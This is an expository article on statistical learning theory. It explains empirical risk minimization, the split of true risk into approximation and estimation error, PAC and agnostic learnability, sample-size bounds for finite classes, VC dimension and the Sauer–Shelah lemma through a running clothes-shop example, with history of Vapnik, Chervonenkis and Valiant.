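# Uniform convergence, PAC guarantees and the choice of a hypothesis class

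## The learning problem and the two kinds of error

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule that fits past examples will also work on new ones. Its usual problem is classification, in which a program receives examples labelled with the right answers and must produce a rule for classifying new ones. The theory developed in Moscow in the 1960s and, separately, in American computer science in the 1980s. Its central result guarantees that, with enough data, a learner that picks the best-fitting rule from a suitably limited collection will do almost as well as the best rule in that collection, though even that rule may perform badly.

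### The set-up

Suppose a clothes shop sells a jacket in size medium and wants to predict, from a customer's height and weight, whether it will fit. Each time somebody tries the jacket on, an assistant writes down the two measurements and the outcome. After 200 customers the shop has to settle on a rule. (The example adapts one from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, who asked how to learn the concept of a man's "medium build" from a database of heights and weights.)

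The pair of measurements is the input, x. The outcome is the label, y, which is 1 if the jacket fits and 0 if it does not. A hypothesis, h, is a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, including combinations of height and weight that no customer has had yet. The 200 records are the training sample, S, and its size, m, is 200.

The theory treats each customer as a random draw from a probability distribution D over pairs of input and label. D determines both how common each combination of height and weight is and how often the jacket fits people who have it. The jacket may fit only some of the people with the same height and weight, since two men of 178 cm and 80 kg can differ in the shoulders. The shop does not know D, and the theory assumes nothing about its shape. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) describes the distribution as "determined arbitrarily by nature".

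Two numbers now describe how good a hypothesis is. Its true risk is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from D:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

Its training error is the share of the sample that it mislabels:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } S \text{ with } h(x) \neq y}{m}$$

A rule that gets 30 of the 200 recorded customers wrong has a training error of 15%. The shop can calculate this from its records, but it cares about the true risk, which it cannot calculate because it does not know D. The obvious approach, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is to choose the hypothesis with the lowest training error and hope that its true risk is also low.

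### What the draws have to be like

The hope is justified only if the sample is related to future customers. The theory therefore assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases on which the learner will later use its rule.

*Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015) recounts that when Alexey Chervonenkis and Vladimir Vapnik, the theory's founders, first posed the problem in autumn 1962, it did not involve probability. A teacher labels objects using one of N known rules, and the learner eliminates every rule that disagrees with the labels. They hoped that about log N well-chosen examples would leave only the teacher's rule, much as a few weighings can find a counterfeit coin in a large pile. A simple case showed that this was not always possible. Suppose there are 1,000 objects and 1,001 rules, where each of the first 1,000 rules labels exactly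 one object as positive, a different one for each rule, and the last rule labels none as positive. If the teacher uses the last rule, each example eliminates at most one other rule, so the learner needs all 1,000 examples rather than about ten.

In March 1963 the two began to assume that examples come independently from a fixed but unknown source. They no longer required the learner to find the teacher's exact rule, only one that rarely disagreed with it on draws from that source. This makes the rivals in the example harmless, because a rule that is wrong about one very rare object is nearly right. Bad rules are also easy to catch, because a given rule that errs on more than 5% of draws has a chance of less than 0.95^200, or about one in 28,000, of getting through 200 independent draws without a mistake.

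Both halves of the assumption can fail in the clothes shop. If families tend to come in together, the 200 records include brothers of similar build and carry less information than records of 200 unrelated customers would. And if the shop wants the rule for its website, the people who order online may be younger or heavier than those who walk in, so the true risk in the theory is the risk for the wrong population. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of the theory, reports disagreement over how often the assumption is plausible. The statistician Peter Grünwald thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, while Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. Sterkenburg also compares the assumption to the philosophical premise that nature is uniform, which lets us reason from past to future. Every guarantee in the theory rests on the assumption,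 and a large sample does not make up for its failure, even if the shop collects 20,000 records from the wrong population.

### Why a class of rules has to come first

Even under this assumption, ERM still fails if the learner may choose from all possible rules. Suppose the shop records height and weight in ten bands each, giving 100 possible inputs, and its customers cover 60 of them. A rule that does as well as possible on those 60 can give any answers on the other 40. There are 2^40 (more than a trillion) ways to choose those answers, and all the resulting rules have the same training error. For any unseen input, half of these rules predict yes and half predict no, so the data give no basis for choosing between the two answers.

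Finer measurement makes things worse because it lets a rule memorize the sample. If the assistant records height to the millimetre and weight to the gram, almost no combination occurs twice. A rule can then predict a fit for the exact measurements of the customers the jacket fitted, and no fit for everyone else. Its training error is zero. If the jacket fits 40% of customers, the rule's true risk is about 40%, since it is wrong about nearly every new customer the jacket would fit. Another rule that memorizes the sample but predicts a fit for everyone else also has zero training error, and its true risk is about 60%.

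So the learner needs some reason, other than fit to the sample, to favour certain rules. Machine learning researchers call any such reason an inductive bias. Statistical learning theory expresses it as a set of admissible hypotheses, the hypothesis class H, chosen before looking at the data. ERM then searches only inside H. The shop might admit only rules of the form "the jacket fits if height lies between a and b and weight lies between c and d", each of which is an upright rectangle on a chart of height against weight. Blumer and colleagues defined medium build by such a rectangle, from 5'4" to 6'0" and from 150 to 185 pounds.

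A shop has to choose its class before looking at the data, because afterwards it could choose the class whose only member is the memorizing rule. That class is as small as possible and its rule has zero training error, but the rule is still useless on new data.

Sterkenburg describes the procedure as two steps. A person chooses the class, and then an algorithm searches within it. Sterkenburg also points out an earlier human choice, to measure height and weight and not, say, chest and arm length.

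### Splitting the true risk

Write h_S for the hypothesis that ERM picks from H on the sample S. Its true risk splits into two parts:

$$L_D(h_S) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} L_D(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\Big(L_D(h_S) - \min_{h \in H} L_D(h)\Big)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

This decomposition holds for every sample and every distribution, since it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. It is useful because the two parts have different causes and different remedies.

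The approximation error is the lowest true risk of any hypothesis in H, and it measures how well the class suits the problem. It depends on H and D but not on the sample, so collecting more data does not change it. The estimation error is the difference between the true risk of h_S and the approximation error. It arises because the learner chooses h_S using a finite sample, and the peculiarities of 200 particular customers may lead it to a hypothesis other than the best one in H. The estimation error cannot be negative, because h_S is a member of H.

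Part of the approximation error remains whatever hypothesis class the shop chooses. Perhaps the jacket fits seven in ten customers who are 178 cm tall and weigh 80 kg. The best prediction for them is yes, which is wrong three times in ten. A rule that predicts the more frequent label for every input has the lowest true risk of any rule, called the Bayes risk. The shop cannot write this rule down because it does not know D. The Bayes risk also depends on what the shop measures. If the assistant measured chest size as well, some of the apparent randomness might disappear and the Bayes risk would fall.

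To illustrate how the parts of the error change with the hypothesis class, suppose the jacket fits 40% of customers, the Bayes risk is 6%, and the shop runs ERM on the same 200 exact records with four different classes.

| Class | Approximation error | Estimation error | True risk of the chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "always yes" and "always no" | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Upright rectangles | 15% | 3% | 18% |
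| Rectangles at any tilt | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Every possible rule | 6% | 34% | 40% |

Each class contains the one above it, so the approximation error cannot increase down the column, and its lower limit is the Bayes risk of 6%. Upright rectangles do badly because taller people of the same build weigh more, so the region where the jacket fits slopes across the chart. An upright rectangle either cuts off the ends of that region or includes people the jacket doesn't fit. Of the 15% in that row, 6 points are Bayes risk and 9 come from restricting the class to upright rectangles. With 20,000 customers instead of 200, the 3% estimation error might shrink to a fraction of a point, but the best upright rectangle would still be wrong 15% of the time. The memorizing rule in the last row has the lowest training error, but its true risk is no better than that of always saying no.

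The shop, of course, sees none of these columns. It sees training errors.

Terminology varies between texts. Some authors subtract the Bayes risk and call only the remainder "approximation error", which would be 9% for the upright rectangles. The Oxford lecture slides *Foundations of machine learning* (Kasy, 2026) include the Bayes risk in the approximation error, as do the figures above. Many treatments also add a third term for an algorithm's failure to find the true minimizer of training error, which is hard to compute for some classes. According to *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013), separating approximation, estimation and computation was one of the achievements of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, since earlier arguments for particular learning machines had not distinguished them.

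### Two traditions

The two began working together in 1962 at a control-science institute in Moscow, Vapnik as a new doctoral student and Chervonenkis as a recently hired engineer. The American engineer W. H. Highleyman had proposed ERM that year. He argued that the training error of any rule approaches its true risk as the sample grows, so minimizing training error must eventually minimize true risk. In Moscow, Yakov Khurgin and a student used this argument to estimate that about 300 observations would bring a learner within 10% of the best rule, with no restriction on the rules.

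Chervonenkis thought this was a mistake, and he and Khurgin argued about it in the summer of 1965. The law of large numbers covers a rule fixed in advance, whereas ERM picks the rule that happens to look best on the sample. Chervonenkis compared this to walking into a venereal clinic in Moscow, where the chance of meeting an infected person is much greater than the minute chance of meeting one at random in the city. Khurgin complained that his opponents were demanding "uniform convergence", meaning that training error must be close to true risk for all the rules at once, and Chervonenkis agreed that they were.

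By the end of 1966, Vapnik and Chervonenkis had worked out for which classes of events relative frequencies converge uniformly to probabilities. Statisticians were slow to take an interest. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, relate that Boris Gnedenko, a leading probabilist who was given the announcement of this result to read, told Vapnik and Chervonenkis that their work was not statistics. The announcement came out in 1968, and the full proofs followed in Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*.

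In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which classes of concepts a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps, with high probability and small error. Others later called this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Blumer and colleagues joined the two lines of work in a 1986 conference paper and a full 1989 version. They showed that a measure from the Moscow theory determines which classes are learnable in Valiant's sense if running time is ignored. Sterkenburg (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that the usual textbook account combines the two but separates out Valiant's concern for computation.

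The merger also removed the assumption that the concept to be learned belongs to the class H. Valiant made this assumption, as did Blumer and colleagues in their main results, and Sterkenburg calls it very strong. It makes the approximation error zero, so only the estimation error matters. Without the assumption, the learner has to come close only to the best hypothesis in H, however poor that hypothesis is. Kasy points out in a set of slides that this requirement is easier to meet when the class is smaller, and that the theory bounds the estimation error. This leaves the approximation error, which depends on the class. The shop has to choose between upright boxes, tilted boxes and many other classes before it sees any data, and the choice may matter more than any number of extra customers, but it is still unclear what the shop could base it on.

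## Uniform convergence and PAC guarantees

Once the shop has chosen a class, learning theorists can calculate how many customers it needs in its sample for ERM to come close to the best rule in that class.

### One rule and many rules

The calculation starts with a single rule. Before anyone tries on the jacket, the manager guesses that it fits everybody between 170 and 182 cm tall. Each of the 200 customers is then an independent test of the guess, and its training error is the average of 200 outcomes, counting 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the true risk as the sample grows. The law gives no figure for a sample of 200, but an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 does:

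$$P\big[\,|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\,\big]\;\le\;2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

The probability is over random samples of m customers, and ε is the gap the shop wants to rule out. For m = 200 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2e^(−4), or about 3.7%. The training error of the manager's guess will probably be within ten percentage points of its true risk, whatever the distribution D.

Like the law of large numbers, the inequality holds only for a rule chosen before the data are seen, but ERM picks its rule afterwards. Chervonenkis raised this objection to Khurgin. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) says the difference seems subtle but lets ERM "go completely wrong".

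Suppose the shop has 1,000 useless rules, each made by tossing a coin for every combination of height and weight, so each has a true risk of about 50%. On 200 customers a typical rule makes about 100 mistakes, but the luckiest of the thousand will make only about 77. ERM picks that one, and the shop sees a training error of 38% or 39% for a rule that is no better than a coin. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each rule separately. Any one rule had only a small chance of being so lucky, but among a thousand, at least one was likely to be about that lucky.

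For any one rule, then, the error on most samples is close to the true error. But different samples can be misleading about different rules, so most samples may be misleading about at least one rule. If the shop allows every possible rule, every sample is misleading about the rule that memorizes it.

### Representative samples

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, call a sample ε-representative for a class H if

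$$|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } h\in H$$

If a sample is ε-representative with ε = 0.05, every rule in the class has a training error within five percentage points of its true risk. The same sample may be representative for upright rectangles but not for a larger class.

A class has the uniform convergence property if large samples are probably representative for it. In symbols, there is a function m_UC such that for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every sample size m ≥ m_UC(ε, δ),

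$$P_{S\sim D^m}\big[\,|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } h\in H\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

The notation S ∼ D^m means that the sample consists of m independent draws from D. The shop chooses a tolerance ε and a probability of failure δ, and some number of customers is then enough to meet them. With that many customers, the training errors of all the hypotheses in the class are within ε of their true risks at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The words "for every h" are inside the probability here, whereas Hoeffding's inequality covers one h at a time. The same number of customers must be enough for every distribution, so the shop can look it up without knowing anything about its customers.

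The hypotheses in H can be pictured along a horizontal axis, with true risk and training error plotted as two curves above it. As the sample grows, the training-error curve approaches the true-risk curve at each point, but it may do so much more slowly at some points than at others. At any given sample size, the training error could still be far below the true risk at some point, and ERM chooses the hypothesis with the lowest training error. Uniform convergence keeps the entire training-error curve within ε of the true-risk curve.

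Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved the first uniform convergence result in the 1930s. They showed that, as the sample grows, the share of it lying below a threshold approaches the true probability for all thresholds at once.

### PAC learnability

Uniform convergence is a property of training errors, but the shop cares about the true risk of the rule it ends up with, which PAC learnability concerns.

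The original version keeps Valiant's assumption that some hypothesis in H has a true risk of zero. Theorists call the distributions that satisfy it realizable. In the shop, this would mean that some rectangle separates the customers the jacket fits from all the others without a single exception. H is PAC learnable if there are a learner A and a function m_H such that for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every realizable D and every m ≥ m_H(ε, δ),

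$$P_{S\sim D^m}\big[\,L_D(A(S))\le\varepsilon\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

where A(S) is the hypothesis that the learner returns for the sample S.

The order of the conditions matters. The learner and the function are fixed first, so the same learner and the same table of sample sizes must work for every accuracy, confidence and distribution chosen later. The shop may then ask for any accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, with both ε and δ greater than zero. The distribution comes last and can be any realizable one. The probability is over the draw of the sample.

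Neither ε nor δ can be zero in general. The shop might happen to see 200 customers of nearly the same build, and δ allows for that bad luck. Even an ordinary sample will miss some detail, such as how the jacket fits the few very tall and very thin customers, and ε allows for the resulting error.

The agnostic version drops that assumption and covers every distribution over pairs of input and label. The requirement becomes

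$$P_{S\sim D^m}\big[\,L_D(A(S))\le\min_{h\in H}L_D(h)+\varepsilon\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

David Haussler formally stated this version in 1992. Sutherland (2025) explains in the lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* that it is called "agnostic" because it is indifferent to whether a perfect hypothesis exists. The new term on the right is the approximation error, so ε now bounds only the estimation error. If D is realizable, the approximation error is zero, so any learner that satisfies the agnostic definition also satisfies the realizable one.

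The agnostic definition covers more cases but requires less of the learner in each. For the class containing only "always yes" and "always no", a learner that misclassifies 41% of customers has succeeded, because the better of the two rules misclassifies 40%. In the realizable case, the learner's true risk itself must be small.

### Deriving the bound for a finite class

For a class with a finite number of hypotheses, |H|, the proof of agnostic learnability is short and has three steps.

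By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a hypothesis fixed in advance has an error on a sample of m examples that differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²).

The second step extends this to the whole class with the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. A sample fails to be ε-representative if it misleads about the first hypothesis, or the second, or any other. Adding |H| copies of the same bound gives

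$$P\big[\,S \text{ is not } \varepsilon\text{-representative}\,\big]\;\le\;2|H|\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

The bound is proportional to the number of hypotheses but shrinks exponentially as m grows. Its right-hand side is at most δ once m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²). Every finite class therefore has the uniform convergence property.

The last step leads from representative samples to ERM and involves no probability at all. Let h* be the best hypothesis in the class and h_S the one that ERM picks. If the sample is ε-representative, then

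$$L_D(h_S)\;\le\;L_S(h_S)+\varepsilon\;\le\;L_S(h^*)+\varepsilon\;\le\;L_D(h^*)+2\varepsilon$$

The outer two inequalities hold because the sample is representative, and the middle one holds because ERM picks a hypothesis with the lowest training error, so h* cannot have a lower one. For example, if the best rectangle has a true risk of 15% and the sample is 0.05-representative, its training error is at most 20%. The rectangle that ERM picks has a training error no higher than that, so its true risk is at most 25%.

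The tolerance counts twice because ERM may flatter the hypothesis it picks and undervalue the best one. For an estimation error of at most ε, the shop therefore needs an ε/2-representative sample. Putting ε/2 into the formula for m gives the result:

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If the shop wants to come within ten percentage points of the best rule with 95% confidence, then ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For 1,000 hypotheses, the formula gives 200 × ln(40,000), or 2,120 customers after rounding up. For a million hypotheses, it gives 3,501.

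If the shop could assume that some rule in the class is perfect, it would need far fewer training examples. ERM would then always find a rule with no training errors, and it could fail only by choosing a bad rule that made no training errors by luck. A rule with true risk above ε makes no errors on m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). By the union bound, m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the probability of choosing such a rule at or below δ. The table compares the sample sizes with and without this assumption for the same ε and δ.

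| Hypotheses in the class | Customers needed if one is perfect | Customers needed with no such assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 169 | 3,501 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 238 | 4,883 |

When the shop is looking for a perfect rule, it can eliminate any rule that makes a single mistake. Otherwise it has to tell a rule that is wrong 15% of the time from one that is wrong 25% of the time, and both make plenty of mistakes. This is why ε appears squared in the agnostic formula. For 1,000 hypotheses, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the requirement from 2,120 customers to 8,478. Increasing confidence requires far fewer extra customers. With ε at 0.1, cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only 460.

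If the assistant records height in whole centimetres from 150 to 199 and weight in whole kilograms from 50 to 129, there are 1,275 possible ranges of height and 3,240 of weight, which makes 4,131,000 upright rectangles. By the formula, the shop then needs 3,785 customers. With exact measurements the number of rectangles is infinite and the formula gives no answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest a rough workaround. A computer stores each edge of the rectangle in, say, 64 bits, so a program can represent at most 2^256 rectangles, and the formula then gives 36,227 customers. It is odd for the answer to depend on the number format, though, and for infinite classes the VC dimension replaces the count.

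### How loose the numbers are

These sample sizes are all sufficient, but the shop may manage with fewer customers. Sutherland remarks that computer scientists tend to ask how many examples a given error requires, while statisticians ask what error a given number of examples allows. For the statisticians' question, the bound with 200 customers and 1,000 rules guarantees only that ERM comes within 33 percentage points of the best rule. That guarantee is almost worthless, though ERM might do much better.

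Some of the slack comes from the proof. It requires that no hypothesis look much better or much worse on the sample than it is, but the second requirement is needed only for the best hypothesis. Sutherland's version uses this to replace 2|H| in the formula with |H| + 1, which lowers the number of examples required for 1,000 hypotheses from 2,120 to 1,981. The union bound also adds up the failure probabilities as if no two hypotheses ever failed on the same sample. Two rectangles that differ by a centimetre will nearly always fail together, so the true probability of failure is lower than the sum.

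The rest of the slack comes from requiring the same m to work for every distribution. Sutherland calls this an extremely worst-case notion, but explains that it is attractive because the shop knows its class and its sample size, so it can be sure the guarantee applies without knowing anything about D. The drawback is that the shop needs a sample of customers large enough for the hardest possible distribution. Sterkenburg points to experiments from as early as 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough in practice.

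### The number of hypotheses and their content

The derivation uses only the number of hypotheses in the class, not what they predict. If the shop replaced its 1,000 rectangles with the 1,000 coin-toss rules, 2,120 customers would still bring ERM within ten points of the best rule, even though that rule would be useless.

In 1978, the computer scientist Judea Pearl addressed arguments that simple hypotheses are more credible. According to Sterkenburg, Pearl had proved guarantees for sets of hypotheses with short descriptions, then observed that any other set of the same size would have given identical results, so the short descriptions mattered only because there are few of them.

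Sutherland's notes describe how to produce such substitutes by reversing every hypothesis's answer on any chosen set of inputs. If the shop does this for all inputs, each rectangle becomes the rule that the jacket fits everyone *outside* it. The new class has exactly as many hypotheses as the old one, and learning it requires data from exactly as many customers, though hardly anyone who knows how jackets fit would choose it.

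The shop still has to fix the class in advance. If it adds a promising new rule after looking at the records, the bound has to cover every rule it might have added if the records had been different, and that class may be very large.

### Two guarantees

Uniform convergence gives the shop two guarantees that are easy to confuse. The first, which Sterkenburg calls reliability, is the result derived above, that ERM probably finds a hypothesis close to the best in the class. The second is that the training error of the chosen hypothesis is probably close to its true risk. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this "what you see is what you get", a label taken from Mikhail Belkin.

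Suppose the shop collects its sample of 3,785 customers and ERM returns a rectangle with a training error of 17%. With 95% confidence, the sample is 0.05-representative. If it is, the rectangle's true risk is between 12% and 22%, and at most ten percentage points above that of the best rectangle. Both conclusions follow from the same event, so the 95% confidence applies to both together.

Reliability compares the chosen rectangle's true risk with that of the best rectangle, which the shop cannot observe and which may be high or low. The training-error guarantee gives an absolute figure, which also provides some evidence about the quality of the class. This guarantee does not depend on ERM. If the owner ignores the calculation and picks a rectangle because its edges are round numbers, that rectangle's training error is still within five points of its true risk, because the sample is representative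 for every rectangle. This is useful in practice, since many learning programs only approximately minimize training error.

Uniform convergence is enough to prove that a class is learnable, but it is not always necessary. With two labels and the error measure used here, a class is learnable exactly when it has the uniform convergence property. In other settings this equivalence does not always hold. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) lists examples from classification with many labels, estimating an average with missing data, and some high-dimensional linear problems, where a learner succeeds even though training errors across the class do not converge uniformly.

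### Before and after the sample

The 95% in these guarantees is a probability over the samples the shop might draw. Once the sample is drawn, the shop's rectangle has a fixed true risk, which either is or isn't within five points of 17%. The theorem covers the procedure of drawing 3,785 customers and running ERM, so it does not imply a 95% chance that this particular rectangle is good.

Suppose each of 1,000 shops in a chain carries out the procedure with its own customers. On average, at most 50 of them will draw an unrepresentative sample. Suppose also that the best rectangle in every town has a true risk of 15%, although nobody knows this. Any shop with a representative sample must then get a training error of at least 10%. The procedure has therefore failed at every shop that reports 8%, even though it fails at most 5% of the time across the chain.

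The shop needs a further step of reasoning to get from the guarantee to a conclusion about one rectangle. Sterkenburg describes two candidates from classical statistics, one of which follows Ronald Fisher. On this argument, either the training error is close to the true risk or something exceptional has happened, and since it is reasonable to rule out exceptional events, the training error is close. This is persuasive as long as the shop has no sign that its sample is peculiar. If hardly any of its 3,785 customers are under 185 cm, the shop can no longer rule out an exceptional event so easily, even though the theorem is still true.

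The other candidate follows Jerzy Neyman and concerns policy. Suppose the shop always acts as if the training error were accurate, for instance by discarding the rule and trying another class whenever the error is high. Over many jackets, it will go wrong in only a small fraction of cases. That is a good reason to adopt the policy, but it doesn't settle whether the shop has gone wrong with this jacket.

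Saying directly that this rectangle is probably good would require probability in another sense, as a degree of belief. Calculating a degree of belief usually starts with probabilities for the different distributions D might be, which the theory deliberately does not assume. Sterkenburg mentions this difficulty but accepts, as most people who use the theory do, that guarantees about procedures provide a justification.

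In practice, the shop would probably check the rectangle on new customers who played no part in choosing it. The rectangle is then a single rule fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, and 738 new customers are enough to estimate its true risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, far fewer than the 3,785 needed to cover every rectangle at once. Fisher's or Neyman's step is still needed, though, because that 95% is also a probability over the customers who might have come in.

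## VC dimension and the fundamental theorem

With exact measurements there are infinitely many upright rectangles, so the shop can't get a sample size from a bound that counts hypotheses. But two rectangles that enclose the same people among the 200 customers in the records make the same predictions about all 200 and have the same training error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted the different ways a class can label a finite set of inputs, and that number is finite even when the class is infinite.

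### Shattering

Three customers can be labelled yes or no in 2^3 = 8 ways. A hypothesis class shatters the three customers if, for each labelling, the class contains a hypothesis that produces it. In general, a class H shatters a set of m inputs if its hypotheses produce all 2^m labellings of the set. The VC dimension of H, usually written d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters arbitrarily large finite sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

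To prove that a class has VC dimension d, one shows that it shatters some set of d inputs but no set of d + 1 inputs. The class need not shatter every set of size d.

The VC dimension is the standard measure of a class's capacity, meaning how many different patterns of labels it can fit. Sterkenburg treats low capacity as a form of simplicity, but it is a property of the whole class, not of any single rule in it.

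### Values for some common classes

Suppose the shop predicts fit from height alone and uses only rules of the form "the jacket fits anyone shorter than a". These thresholds can give one customer either label. With two customers of different heights, they cannot accept the taller and reject the shorter, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals ("the jacket fits anyone between a and b") can label two customers of different heights in all four ways. With three customers, they cannot accept the shortest and the tallest and reject the one in between, so their VC dimension is 2.

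Axis-aligned rectangles have VC dimension 4. On a chart of height against weight, they can label four customers in every possible way if the four are at the top, bottom, left and right corners of a diamond. They cannot do this for any five customers, because a rectangle that accepts the tallest, shortest, heaviest and lightest also accepts the one or more who remain.

The shop could also use a half-plane rule, drawing a straight line across the chart and predicting a fit on one side of it. If three customers do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, or leave all three on the same side. Since the shop can choose which side predicts a fit, half-planes produce all eight labellings of the three customers.

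Half-planes cannot shatter any set of four points. If a half-plane contains two points, it also contains the segment between them, and the same holds for the other side of the line. Suppose one of the four points lies inside the triangle that the other three form, or on its edge. Any half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle, so no half-plane can label the corners yes and the remaining point no. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. If one pair of opposite corners is labeled yes and the other pair no, the crossing point lies between two yes corners and between two no corners, so it would have to be on both sides of the line. No half-plane can therefore produce this labeling, and the VC dimension of half-planes is 3.

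Quadratic curves include tilted ellipses, which would suit the sloping region where the jacket fits. A rule of this kind predicts yes wherever

$$q(x_1,x_2)=ax_1^2+bx_1x_2+cx_2^2+dx_1+ex_2+f$$

is positive. It has six coefficients, and its VC dimension is 6. Choose six points that do not all lie on one quadratic curve. Requiring q to equal 1 at the yes points and −1 at the no points gives six linear equations in six unknowns, and these always have a solution. With seven points, the seven values of q depend linearly on only six coefficients, so there are fixed weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the seven values is zero whatever the coefficients are. Reverse the signs of the weights if necessary so that at least one is positive. Then label the points with positive weights yes and the rest no. Any q that produced these labels would make the weighted sum positive, which is impossible.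 The same argument with three coefficients gives another proof that half-planes have VC dimension 3.

In all these examples the VC dimension equals the number of coefficients or edges in the rule, but this isn't true in general. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of rules with a single adjustable number, θ, that predict yes when sin(θx) is positive. For the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, we can get any chosen labels by setting θ to π times a sum. The sum starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first label is no, 100 if the second is no, 1,000 if the third is no, and so on. For the labels yes, no, yes this gives θ = 101π. The three values of θx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. This works for any number of inputs, so the VC dimension is infinite.

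A finite class needs at least 2^k hypotheses to shatter k inputs, so its VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. The shop's 1,000 coin-toss rules therefore have a VC dimension of at most 9. For the 4,131,000 rectangles with edges in whole centimetres and kilograms, the limit is 21, but their VC dimension is still 4.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

A class of VC dimension 3 misses at least one of the 16 labellings of any four inputs. This restriction, though seemingly small, means the class produces only a minute fraction of the labellings of 100 inputs.

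Let τ_H(m), the growth function, be the largest number of labellings that H produces on any m inputs. The lemma is that if H has VC dimension d, then

$$\tau_H(m)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$$

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d = 3 can produce at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 of the 2^100 possible labellings of m = 100 points. Norbert Sauer proved the lemma in answer to a question from Paul Erdős, and Saharon Shelah proved it with Micha Perles for use in mathematical logic. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had their own version.

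| Class | VC dimension | Limit on labellings of 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 101 |
| Intervals | 2 | 5,051 |
| Half-planes | 3 | 166,751 |
| Upright rectangles | 4 | 4,087,976 |
| Quadratic curves | 6 | 1,271,427,896 |
| Sine rules | infinite | 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30 |

Thresholds and intervals reach their limits exactly. Half-planes stay well below theirs, with at most 9,902 labellings.

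The proof uses a stronger fact, that on any finite set of inputs a class produces at most as many labellings as it shatters subsets, counting the empty set. For example, intervals produce 7 of the 8 labellings of three heights, and they shatter 7 subsets: the empty set, the three single heights and the three pairs. A class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d members, so the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets with d members or fewer, which is the sum in the lemma.

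We can prove the stronger fact by adding one input at a time, showing that if it holds for every class on 99 customers, it also holds for 100. Each labelling of the 99 extends to the 100th customer in one way or in both, so the number of labellings of all 100 is the number for the 99 plus the number that extend in both ways. By assumption, the number for the 99 is at most the number of shattered subsets that exclude the 100th customer. If the labellings that extend in both ways shatter some subset of the 99, the full class also shatters that subset with the 100th customer added. By the same assumption, the number of these labellings is therefore at most the number of shattered subsets that include the 100th customer. Adding the two bounds proves the fact for 100.

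Once m exceeds d + 1, the sum is at most (em/d)^d, which grows as m^d for fixed d. So either, for every m, a class produces all 2^m labellings of some set of m points, or its growth function eventually rises no faster than a fixed power of m.

### The ghost sample

The number of labellings cannot directly replace |H| in the union bound. Two rectangles that agree on all 200 customers have the same training error, but they may disagree about people outside the sample, so their true risks can differ. To get round this, Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagined a second sample of m customers, now called a ghost sample because nobody collects it.

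Suppose some hypothesis has a training error more than ε away from its true risk. If mε² is at least 2, its error on the ghost sample will be within ε/2 of its true risk at least half the time, and its error rates on the two samples will then differ by more than ε/2. The probability that the real sample is unrepresentative is therefore at most twice the probability that some hypothesis has error rates more than ε/2 apart on the two samples.

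Now only 2m customers matter, and on them the class produces at most τ_H(2m) labellings. Take one of these labellings and pair each real customer with a ghost customer. Since all 2m come independently from the same distribution, swapping the members of a pair at random changes no probabilities. A large difference between the two samples would then require most of the coin tosses that decide the swaps to favour the same side. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most 2e^(−mε²/8). The union bound over the labellings gives

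$$P\big[\,S \text{ is not } \varepsilon\text{-representative}\,\big]\;\le\;4\,\tau_H(2m)\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$$

If d is finite, τ_H(2m) grows like a power of m while the exponential shrinks much faster, so the bound goes to zero. If d is infinite, τ_H(2m) is 2^(2m), which grows faster than the exponential shrinks, so the bound is useless.

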